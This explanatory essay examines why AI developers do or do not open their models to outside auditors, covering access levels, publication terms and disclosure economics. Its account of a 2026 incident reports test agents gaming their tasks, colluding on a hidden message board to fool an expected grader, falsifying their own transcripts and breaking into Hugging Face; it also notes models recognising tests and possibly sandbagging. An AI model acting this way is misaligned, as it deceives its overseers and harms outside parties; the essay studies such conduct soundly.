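# Incentives for AI developers to take part in external risk assessment and stakeholder engagement

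## What external risk assessment asks of an AI developer

In external risk assessment, people outside an AI developer work to find, measure or check the risks of its models and practices. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and releases advanced general-purpose AI models. People use these models to write software, look up medical advice and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help someone launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a model may also cause unintended harm.

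Developers test for such dangers themselves. Outsiders who want to check those tests, or look for dangers the developer overlooked, are limited because the unreleased models, the internal records and the staff who could explain them are all inside the company. External assessment therefore depends on the access the developer gives, which can range from a public product login to years of access to meeting notes and training records.

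### Four activities and the questions behind them

Risk scanning is a systematic search for risks that are new or not yet well understood, to identify which ones deserve concern. It usually involves many experts and organisations. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 international experts prioritise AI risks using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds.

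An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Even a simple measurement like this requires someone to read what the model did. The first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

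An audit is an independent check, using non-public information, of whether a developer's claims about itself are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts that review among the first real audits in the field, at the lowest of the paper's four levels.

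Stakeholder engagement is organised exchange between a developer and the people and organisations affected by its technology or responsible for it, including users, critics, regulators and other industries. The developer aims to learn how its technology affects people and what they would accept. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company consults a network of physicians and an expert council about its work on mental health and user well-being.

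Brundage and colleagues call any measurement of a system or a company an "evaluation", while OpenAI uses that word for a single test and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews. The narrower sense of "evaluation" is useful because a developer's flagship model can pass every test while an internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined, or while thieves could copy the model files from a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when assessors draw a wrong conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one part of it.

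Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides the work differently in his notes on third-party assessment. Some assessors generate facts, for example by trying to break a safety filter. Others analyse existing evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's report. Buck thinks the two jobs need quite different skills and finds it odd that so many papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat them as one. *Frontier AI Auditing* does allow a lead auditor to bring in specialist subcontractors, so a single audit can combine different skills. The distinction still matters to the developer, because generating facts requires access to the model and computing time, while analysing evidence requires documents and answers from staff.

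### Who does the work

Governments have set up institutes for external risk assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, both test models before release. Ten governments and blocs, including Kenya and the European Union, work together on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Non-profit evaluators include METR and SecureBio, which tests what models know about dangerous biology. Commercial firms also do specialist work. OpenAI names Irregular as one of its external cybersecurity testing partners.

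Academics contribute methods and much of the criticism. At a workshop that Stanford HAI wrote up, keynote speaker Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Expert panels can also test a model directly. OpenAI invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on GPT-5 and score how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

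Commercial auditors comparable to those who check company accounts barely existed for AI at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues want private firms to audit AI and public authorities to set the rules. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that a state which both regulates and audits AI would concentrate a lot of power. Some outsiders may also work inside a developer as embedded evaluators, with access to its internal systems, documents or staff.

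### The ladder of access

The lowest level of access is the public product. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only this as of December 2025. Evaluators who test a product after its release produce their findings too late to affect that release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. Filters around the product may hide what the underlying model can do, and caps on the number of queries may leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

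The next step up is pre-release testing, in which the developer lets a government body or other outsider test a model before the public can use it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (snapshots taken during development) as well as the final candidates for launch. It listed the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI also invited safety researchers to apply to try its next models.

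External assessors also ask for versions of a model with reduced safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Without such a version, a tester who gets a refusal to a question about a pathogen cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Developers can also share reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate steps, which sometimes change the meaning of a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. Anyone who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence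 justified.

At higher levels of access, the developer opens up the workings of the model. Outsiders may retrain it on their own data or see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which most people call grey-box access. White-box access also includes the internal activations and the signals that steer training. Such tests can uncover dangerous behaviour that questions and answers miss, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. The labels are not used consistently. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as black-box access, the most basic kind, but Brundage and colleagues define them as grey-box in their glossary and then list them under black-box access for their lowest audit level. A developer that reports "grey-box access" therefore gives readers little information unless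 it also lists what evaluators could use.

In the most extensive assessments, outside assessors examine the company as well as the model. They might read incident reports, board minutes, release checklists, approval emails and training records, and interview staff about whether anyone follows the written procedure. They can also use logs of computing power to find a large training run that the company never mentioned, which they could not find by testing the public model.

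Evaluators need enough time, whatever their level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed, and they can make little use of extensive internal documents. Charnock and colleagues also warn that one kind of access seldom replaces another. For example, someone who has the full training data but can only ask the model questions may still miss a backdoor.

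Not every assessment needs the deepest level of access. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it ran experiments to find out whether criminals could retrain it into something dangerous. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat these experiments, so the reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results instead, and their recommendations led to changes in the final experiments. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that the right access depends on the assessment's purpose and that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". This is sensible, but a developer that alone decides what is necessary can steer assessors away from its weak spots, even unintentionally.

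### How much confidence an audit buys

Brundage and colleagues turn the ladder into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. It does not rate the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
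| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of model internals, safety documents, interviews across departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, training data, all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
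| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose guesses, and the paper presents them as such. The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to take the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts what staff say, and a typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers get. Auditors try to detect lying by the company only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, they assume the developer will exploit every chance to cheat.

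Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible, even for a willing developer.

### Three grounds for taking part

Developers agree to greater involvement in external risk assessment for different reasons, and the simplest way to tell these apart is to ask what happens to a company that refuses. Participation is a free choice if nothing happens, an induced choice if others have tied the loss of a reward or some harm to refusal, and a legal duty if refusal breaks the law.

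A voluntary programme has no legal penalty for refusing to take part, so firms may join by free choice or because of an inducement. A mandate is a legal duty to take part, with a penalty for refusing. The EU arrangement has elements of both, since a developer chooses whether to sign the code of practice but the AI Act behind it is law.

One possible reward is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm or researcher from some legal liability if they meet stated conditions. A threat can be as mild as a poor assessment. For example, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason. Buck sees the appeal of this approach, because the worst performers have a reason to stay silent if assessors simply make a best guess. He also sees that it can make ratings less credible. Some people at Google DeepMind trusted the ratings on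 the website AI Lab Watch less after it rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it.

Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often undergo assessments that no law requires, and infer that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the trouble, which would support leaving assessment voluntary. But companies that volunteer also choose the terms. If a company agrees to a week of black-box testing, it probably expects to benefit from that testing, but this is very little evidence that it would gain from months of interviews and white-box access. Voluntary assessment also allows free-riding, in which developers benefit from others' participation without taking part themselves. If a few careful developers pay for audits and public trust in the whole industry rises, careless developers benefit from that trust too.

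### Two hard cases

A developer that gives a university team free usage credits for its public model, and nothing else, has funded outside research but remains at the lowest level of participation in external risk assessment. The credits are valuable, because a team without money could badly underestimate what a model can do. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing. But a foundation could have paid for the same credits, so the developer has provided nothing that only it could give, and it hasn't opened any of its claims to outside checking. Its participation would go further if the credits came with access to an unreleased model or to a model with its safeguards off. OpenAI treats credits as one form of payment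 to its assessors, alongside the access it gives them.

A developer might give assessors access to everything, from model weights to board minutes, but forbid them to publish. The assessors may still find real dangers that the developer can fix, and the industry body would recognise at least part of this work as "supplementation", meaning extra expertise for the developer's own team. But if only the developer and the assessors see the findings, the work fails as an audit, because an audit is meant to give other people grounds for trust.

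Actual contracts let assessors publish, but with restrictions. Under the excerpts OpenAI has published, assessors need written approval before publishing, and outputs from unreleased models are confidential. One excerpt lifts confidentiality for non-commercial research on publicly available models. OpenAI therefore keeps control over the publication of findings about unreleased models, which are the ones that could still stop a release. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. SecureBio sets itself a stricter rule, under which developers may flag confidential business information for redaction but have no authority to hide unfavourable results.

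A full report on a model's biological abilities might itself be dangerous, and SecureBio too withholds hazardous details. This is a good reason to withhold the details, but not the conclusion. An auditor can give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publish a summary, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Buck calls the general practice of giving the public a conclusion without the private facts behind it "evidence-laundering", a term he means neutrally and expects to replace. Readers then have to trust the assessor, and they have little reason to if the developer can block unfavourable findings. An assessment done with full access but under a publication ban therefore counts as external risk assessment, but it is an audit only if someone outside the company receives the conclusion and the company cannot suppress it.

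## Why outsiders need the developers to take part

The argument for participation has three premises: the most important evidence about a model's risks is private, outsiders cannot reconstruct it by using the public product, and the developer's own account of it is not reliable enough on its own. If all three hold, outsiders cannot judge the risks without evidence that only the developer has.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. During the testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI later let in a few outside investigators, whose findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

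### How much of the evidence is private

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while staff use it internally. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place the model runs. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise argues that much of the risk comes from how developers use and govern their models internally.

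Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it in internal use.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning.

A customer could run some tests but could not check what happened in training, in internal use or in the company's monitoring.

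Outsiders need developers less when harms happen in public. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, users see it and researchers can often reproduce it. NTIA, a US government agency, accepted in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that outsiders can carry out some evaluations without the companies' help. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". Focusing too much on secret models might be one way this happens. Even so, a researcher who can reproduce a failure still doesn't know how often it happens to real users. The developer is in a much better position to find out, because it runs the service.

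### What outsiders can learn without consent

Outsiders can sometimes verify an impressive claim about a model they have never used. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and anyone can download the proofs and check them in minutes, as Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* points out. This is possible because a proof contains everything needed to check it. But a safety claim is usually that a model will *not* do something across a huge range of situations, and no single output can establish that.

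Testers can try many situations through the public product, but the company controls their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes how companies can restrict accounts, block requests and limit what the model does. Even invited testers often have to share one capped connection, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some models also recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-5.5 sometimes seemed to. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could look harmless during evaluation and behave differently afterwards.

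Public documents provide only some of the information outsiders lack. Brundage and colleagues note that these documents rarely include the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

A leak can expose an undisclosed model or test result, but the leaker chooses the documents and readers cannot ask for the missing ones. Court documents can be more complete, because a judge can order a company to hand over records. But a lawsuit usually starts after the harm, covers only what is relevant to the dispute, and may leave trade secrets under seal. Neither leaks nor court documents are much use for learning about a danger in advance.

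Outsiders most need a developer to take part when a model never leaves the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the incident as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to this model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. An outsider could have tested Sol, but only with the public version's filters against hacking requests, which OpenAI had turned off for its own tests. An outsider could not have tested the prototype without OpenAI's help, because it had no public version.

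Outsiders can sometimes detect a hidden model by the damage it does. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face had spotted and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the cause. The security researcher Thorsten Holz slightly overstates the problem when he writes that outside the labs "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened" (Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*). Hugging Face did discover the break-in, but this depended on there being an outside victim with good security. The agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and Hugging Face's logs were no help there.

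### Why the developer's word is not enough

Developers have a reason to make their models look good. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that make and sell AI also help design its evaluations, and that the same evaluations serve as marketing and as evidence about regulation. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares a law under which no one verifies that developers follow their safety plans to a law that requires Walmart to publish its income but provides no auditors.

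Honest figures can also mislead. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how companies reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. From its o3-mini model onward, OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks, and for o3-mini it averaged the score over four attempts. Google averaged over ten attempts for Gemini 3 and seems to have used the whole set, so the two companies' scores are not comparable.

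A developer may also not know the answer to an outsider's question. OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so even an honest answer from the company on the weekend of the attack would not have revealed it.

Developers do sometimes volunteer very damaging information. Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems. OpenAI's report on the incident also covers a longer period than METR's, from before the attack to the days that followed. The developer's account is therefore indispensable, but readers cannot tell whether it is complete or selective. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, criticises the company's report for containing almost no verbatim model reasoning,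 while METR's quotes a good deal of it.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free credits to run AI models for their analysis. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also received the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

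OpenAI had planned on two days. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents selected this way are not representative of the rest. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The extra time also helped, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

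They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. Their reasoning indicates that they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they began large joint projects to fool it, and one of these led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

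METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the examples it found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

Hugging Face could work out much of how the attack unfolded technically from its own systems, and METR drew on Hugging Face's timeline. But Hugging Face could not have counted the agents on OpenAI's private message board, identified the falsified transcripts or learned that the grader the agents feared did not exist. It also could not have read the agents' reasoning, which turned out to matter for understanding their motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring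 worked. A company that accepted the first explanation might have focused on guarding answer keys, which would have done little about agents that could already produce the answers.

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves, and they had to rely on OpenAI's word for some facts.

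### Does access produce evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses the companies' promises to give evaluators access and how to make the results useful. That question is reasonable because the science of evaluation is young. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing methods work poorly for agents because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals.

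Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, wants readers to treat safety evaluations like any other scientific experiment and ask much the same questions. Judged this way, the messages and transcripts behind METR's findings are good evidence that hundreds of agents worked together on the attack, but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI's models behave in general, because they come from one incident in a test full of impossible tasks.

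Some of the analysis is also shaky. Most transcripts were extremely long, so METR handed much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

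Evaluation still has value despite these problems. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim discusses a more familiar problem, that developers may train models on test questions or aim for good scores on known tests. Manheim argues that this makes comparisons very difficult but does not make the results meaningless. Charnock and colleagues argue that poor access also weakens the results.

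However, more access does not make up for a vague question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them, which at least defines the purpose of the access beforehand. The Brookings objection is right that access is not sufficient, but the argument for participation only requires that access be necessary.

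### Can the developer steer the investigation?

Doubts about the science often come with doubts about independence, as in Huo's (2026) NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A developer that cooperates closely with outsiders can influence what they examine, and OpenAI's terms gave it considerable freedom to do so.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also could not ask how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI itself requested the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and the evidence suggests that the test did contribute, but of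 the seven questions this was also the most likely to spread the blame beyond OpenAI.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, other than a high-level description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the prospect of future access can shape an evaluation in this way. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks for full editorial control, which METR did not have.

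*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluation has ended up helping the AI companies. On the LessWrong forum, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* refused to call the investigation independent and thought OpenAI had got good publicity without real scrutiny. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data when their original access proved insufficient.

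Both have a point. The extra visits make a simple cover-up less likely, and they improved the answers to the seven questions. But they added no questions, so the report gives no reassurance about OpenAI's safeguards or about what happened after July 13. Still, without cooperation, the public would have had only Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's version of events, and would probably have been wrong about the motive.

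The commenter who rejected the label "independent" wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter suggested a law that would compel developers to give this access after serious incidents. Such a law could stop developers from choosing the questions, but investigators would still need the company's transcripts and staff who could explain them.

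## Why a developer may prefer to stay out

A developer that lets outsiders examine its models bears most of the burden, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. A company can therefore want the whole industry examined and still not want to go first.

### What participation costs

How much a delay hurts a developer depends on what competitors do. A developer that holds back a finished model for the 20 or more business days that the EU's code considers appropriate may see a rival release first. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over harm to a ChatGPT user, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team under competitive pressure and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. If the allegation is true, a company may cut short even its own safety testing to meet a release date, and would presumably be less willing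 to wait for outsiders. Developers can avoid some of the delay by giving outsiders early versions, but outsiders can't check the final model until it is finished.

Outsiders may also leak secrets. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), sent to the US agency NTIA, Anthropic warned that audits can expose trade secrets and private data, especially when third parties conduct them. It added that these leaks could speed up a race between developers or hostile states and show attackers where a system is weak. The public also has some interest in secrecy, because anyone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards.

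The financial cost matters less, at least for the largest companies. According to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group replied that this was small compared with the cost of development. Staff time is probably scarcer than money. OpenAI's researchers answered METR's questions while the company was also conducting its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

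When outside assessors find a fault, the bad publicity falls on the company that gave them access, even if a rival has the same fault. Something similar happens when a company reports on itself. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) commends OpenAI for publishing its report, then lists four differences between the two companies' incidents, all favourable to Anthropic.

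Finally, testing leaves written records that plaintiffs can use to argue that the company knew about a danger. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accused the company of testing "models it knew to be dangerous". It cites OpenAI's internal policies, a warning from current and former employees, and the company's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also gives counts of the agents involved. These match the counts METR published after OpenAI let its investigators in.

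Publishing documents to reassure people carries the same risk. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, compared OpenAI's safety framework with the company's release of GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The watchdog would have had fewer grounds for its allegation if the framework had promised less.

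A company's lawyers may find it easier to defend not running a test than failing to act on a warning. But ignorance is not a reliable defence. The *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), over a shooting at Florida State University, lists reduced safety testing among OpenAI's faults. California's Attorney General likewise treats OpenAI's learning of the attack from Hugging Face, days later, as evidence of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. Disclosure also doesn't necessarily single a company out. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together.

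### Who gets the benefits

Suppose an outside test costs one developer 10 and produces a lesson worth 4 to each of five developers. The test is worth running because the lesson is worth 20 to the industry, but the developer that pays for it loses 6, while the other four free-ride by getting the lesson for nothing. Each developer does better by not running a test, whatever the others do, even though all five would gain if each ran one, because each would then pay 10 and receive 20.

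A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, point out the same problem in a footnote to a 2006 draft of *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. If competing firms all sold the same product, any firm's spending on learning the product's risks would benefit all of them, which would discourage such spending.

AI models differ, so how much a disclosure helps other developers depends on the finding. A fault peculiar to one model mainly concerns its developer, but a discovery about how agents behave when their tasks are impossible is useful to every company that trains agents. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a useful warning and prompted it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Two weeks later, however, State Attorneys General sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve all potentially relevant documents (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging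 Face*, 2026).

Developers could remove much of the disadvantage of delay by agreeing that everyone will wait for outside tests, but competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation they would permit. Even a perfect agreement would probably produce too little testing, because many of the people whom testing protects are neither developers nor customers.

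The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* gives a more optimistic view of the market, noting that companies already offer certifications and third-party audits voluntarily to appeal to customers. If customers pay more for a product that outsiders have checked, the developer recovers its costs and free-riding matters less. Another commenter told NTIA that market incentives, if they have any effect, probably favour lax audits. Both could be right, since a company that wants a certificate to show customers has little reason to seek a demanding auditor.

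### Can customers treat silence as bad news?

A more ambitious argument for relying on the market is that even companies with something to hide end up disclosing it. Polinsky and Shavell trace this argument to separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

In a hypothetical market, four developers sell products that will cause harm of 0, 20, 40 and 60. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it. Buyers pay 100 minus the harm they expect. If all four developers stay silent, buyers expect the average harm of 30 and pay 70 for each product.

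The safest developer can do better by publishing its harm figure and charging 100. Buyers then expect an average harm of 40 from the other three and pay them 60, so the developer with a harm of 20 publishes too and charges 80. The remaining two have an average harm of 50 and sell at 50, so the developer with a harm of 40 can get 60 by publishing. Only the worst developer is left, and buyers can work out its figure. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, safe developers would invite outsiders in and everyone else would have to follow, without any law.

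The argument fails if disclosure costs enough. Suppose proving a figure costs 15. The two safest developers still publish, but the third would be left with 45 (60 minus 15) and can get 50 by staying silent. Unravelling stops halfway, and buyers can't tell the third developer from the fourth. Besides the auditor's fee, an AI developer has to count the delay, staff time and legal exposure that credible proof involves.

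It also fails if buyers don't know whether a silent company has anything to disclose. In the example every developer knows its own figure, but a real developer may never have run the relevant test. The published version of *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that buyers then can't tell a silent firm with bad results from a firm with no results. Firms with no results would like to prove that they have none, but the model assumes that no private auditor could certify this, because an auditor cannot be sure of finding everything a firm knows.

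Governments can do more because they can demand documents and testimony under threat of punishment. Yet California's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The office counted 27 publicly disclosed incidents, while OpenAI had admitted to more than 80, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Customers could not have inferred the other incidents from the 27 that were disclosed.

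Buyers may also not care enough about safety to pay more for it. The 1981 argument works through the price, so it applies only if buyers expect to suffer the harm themselves. Hugging Face, for example, was not harmed as a customer of the agents that attacked it. Customers who only want a capable model may pay as much for a dangerous one as for a safe one, in which case a safe developer gains nothing by proving its safety.

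### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Companies that won't disclose bad results voluntarily could be required to, but a firm can avoid having bad results by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell analyse this drawback of mandatory disclosure.

Suppose a single product is equally likely to cause harm of 40 or no harm, and nobody knows which. Buyers again pay 100 minus the harm they expect. The expected harm is 20, so the untested product sells for 80.

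Suppose the law requires the firm to publish any test result. A test leads to a price of 100 or 60 with equal probability, which is 80 on average. The firm could get 80 without testing, so it won't pay anything for the test.

Now suppose the firm can hide a bad result. A good result still brings 100. After a bad result, the firm stays silent and gets 80 if buyers assume that silent firms haven't tested. The average is 90, so the test is worth 10 to the firm.

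Buyers may become suspicious of silent firms and pay less for their products. This makes testing more attractive, because an untested firm is also silent and gets the same low price. If a silent firm's product sells for *s*, the test is worth (100 − *s*)/2, which is at least 10 because *s* is never above 80.

| Rule and what buyers believe | Price after a good result | Price after a bad result | Average with a test | Price without a test | Value of the test |
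|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm must publish any result | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| It may hide results; buyers assume silent firms are untested | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| It may hide results; buyers know that half of all firms test | 100 | 73 | 87 | 73 | 13 |
| It may hide results; buyers assume all silent firms have bad results | 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

In the row where half of all firms test, a firm with a bad result can hide among the untested firms. Out of every four firms, two haven't tested, one has a good result and publishes it, and one has a bad result and stays silent. The three silent firms have an average expected harm of about 27, so buyers pay each of them about 73. The firm with the bad result gets about 13 more than its product is worth, and each untested firm gets about 7 less.

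The full model allows for different levels of harm, firms with different testing costs, and buyers who value the product differently. If π(*h*) is the firm's profit when buyers expect harm *h*, then under a duty to disclose, a test is worth the average of π(*h*) minus π at the average harm. Unlike in the example, this value is positive, because a firm that knows the harm can choose a better price and sell a different quantity. But the test is always worth more to a firm that may hide the result, so more firms test when disclosure is voluntary.

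Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Firms run more tests when disclosure is voluntary, so they publish more good news, which helps people who would otherwise have avoided a safe product. Mandatory disclosure makes firms also publish the bad results of the tests they still run. They could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. The case for voluntary disclosure looks weaker for AI than for ordinary products, because people who worry about dangerous models mostly want to know the bad results.

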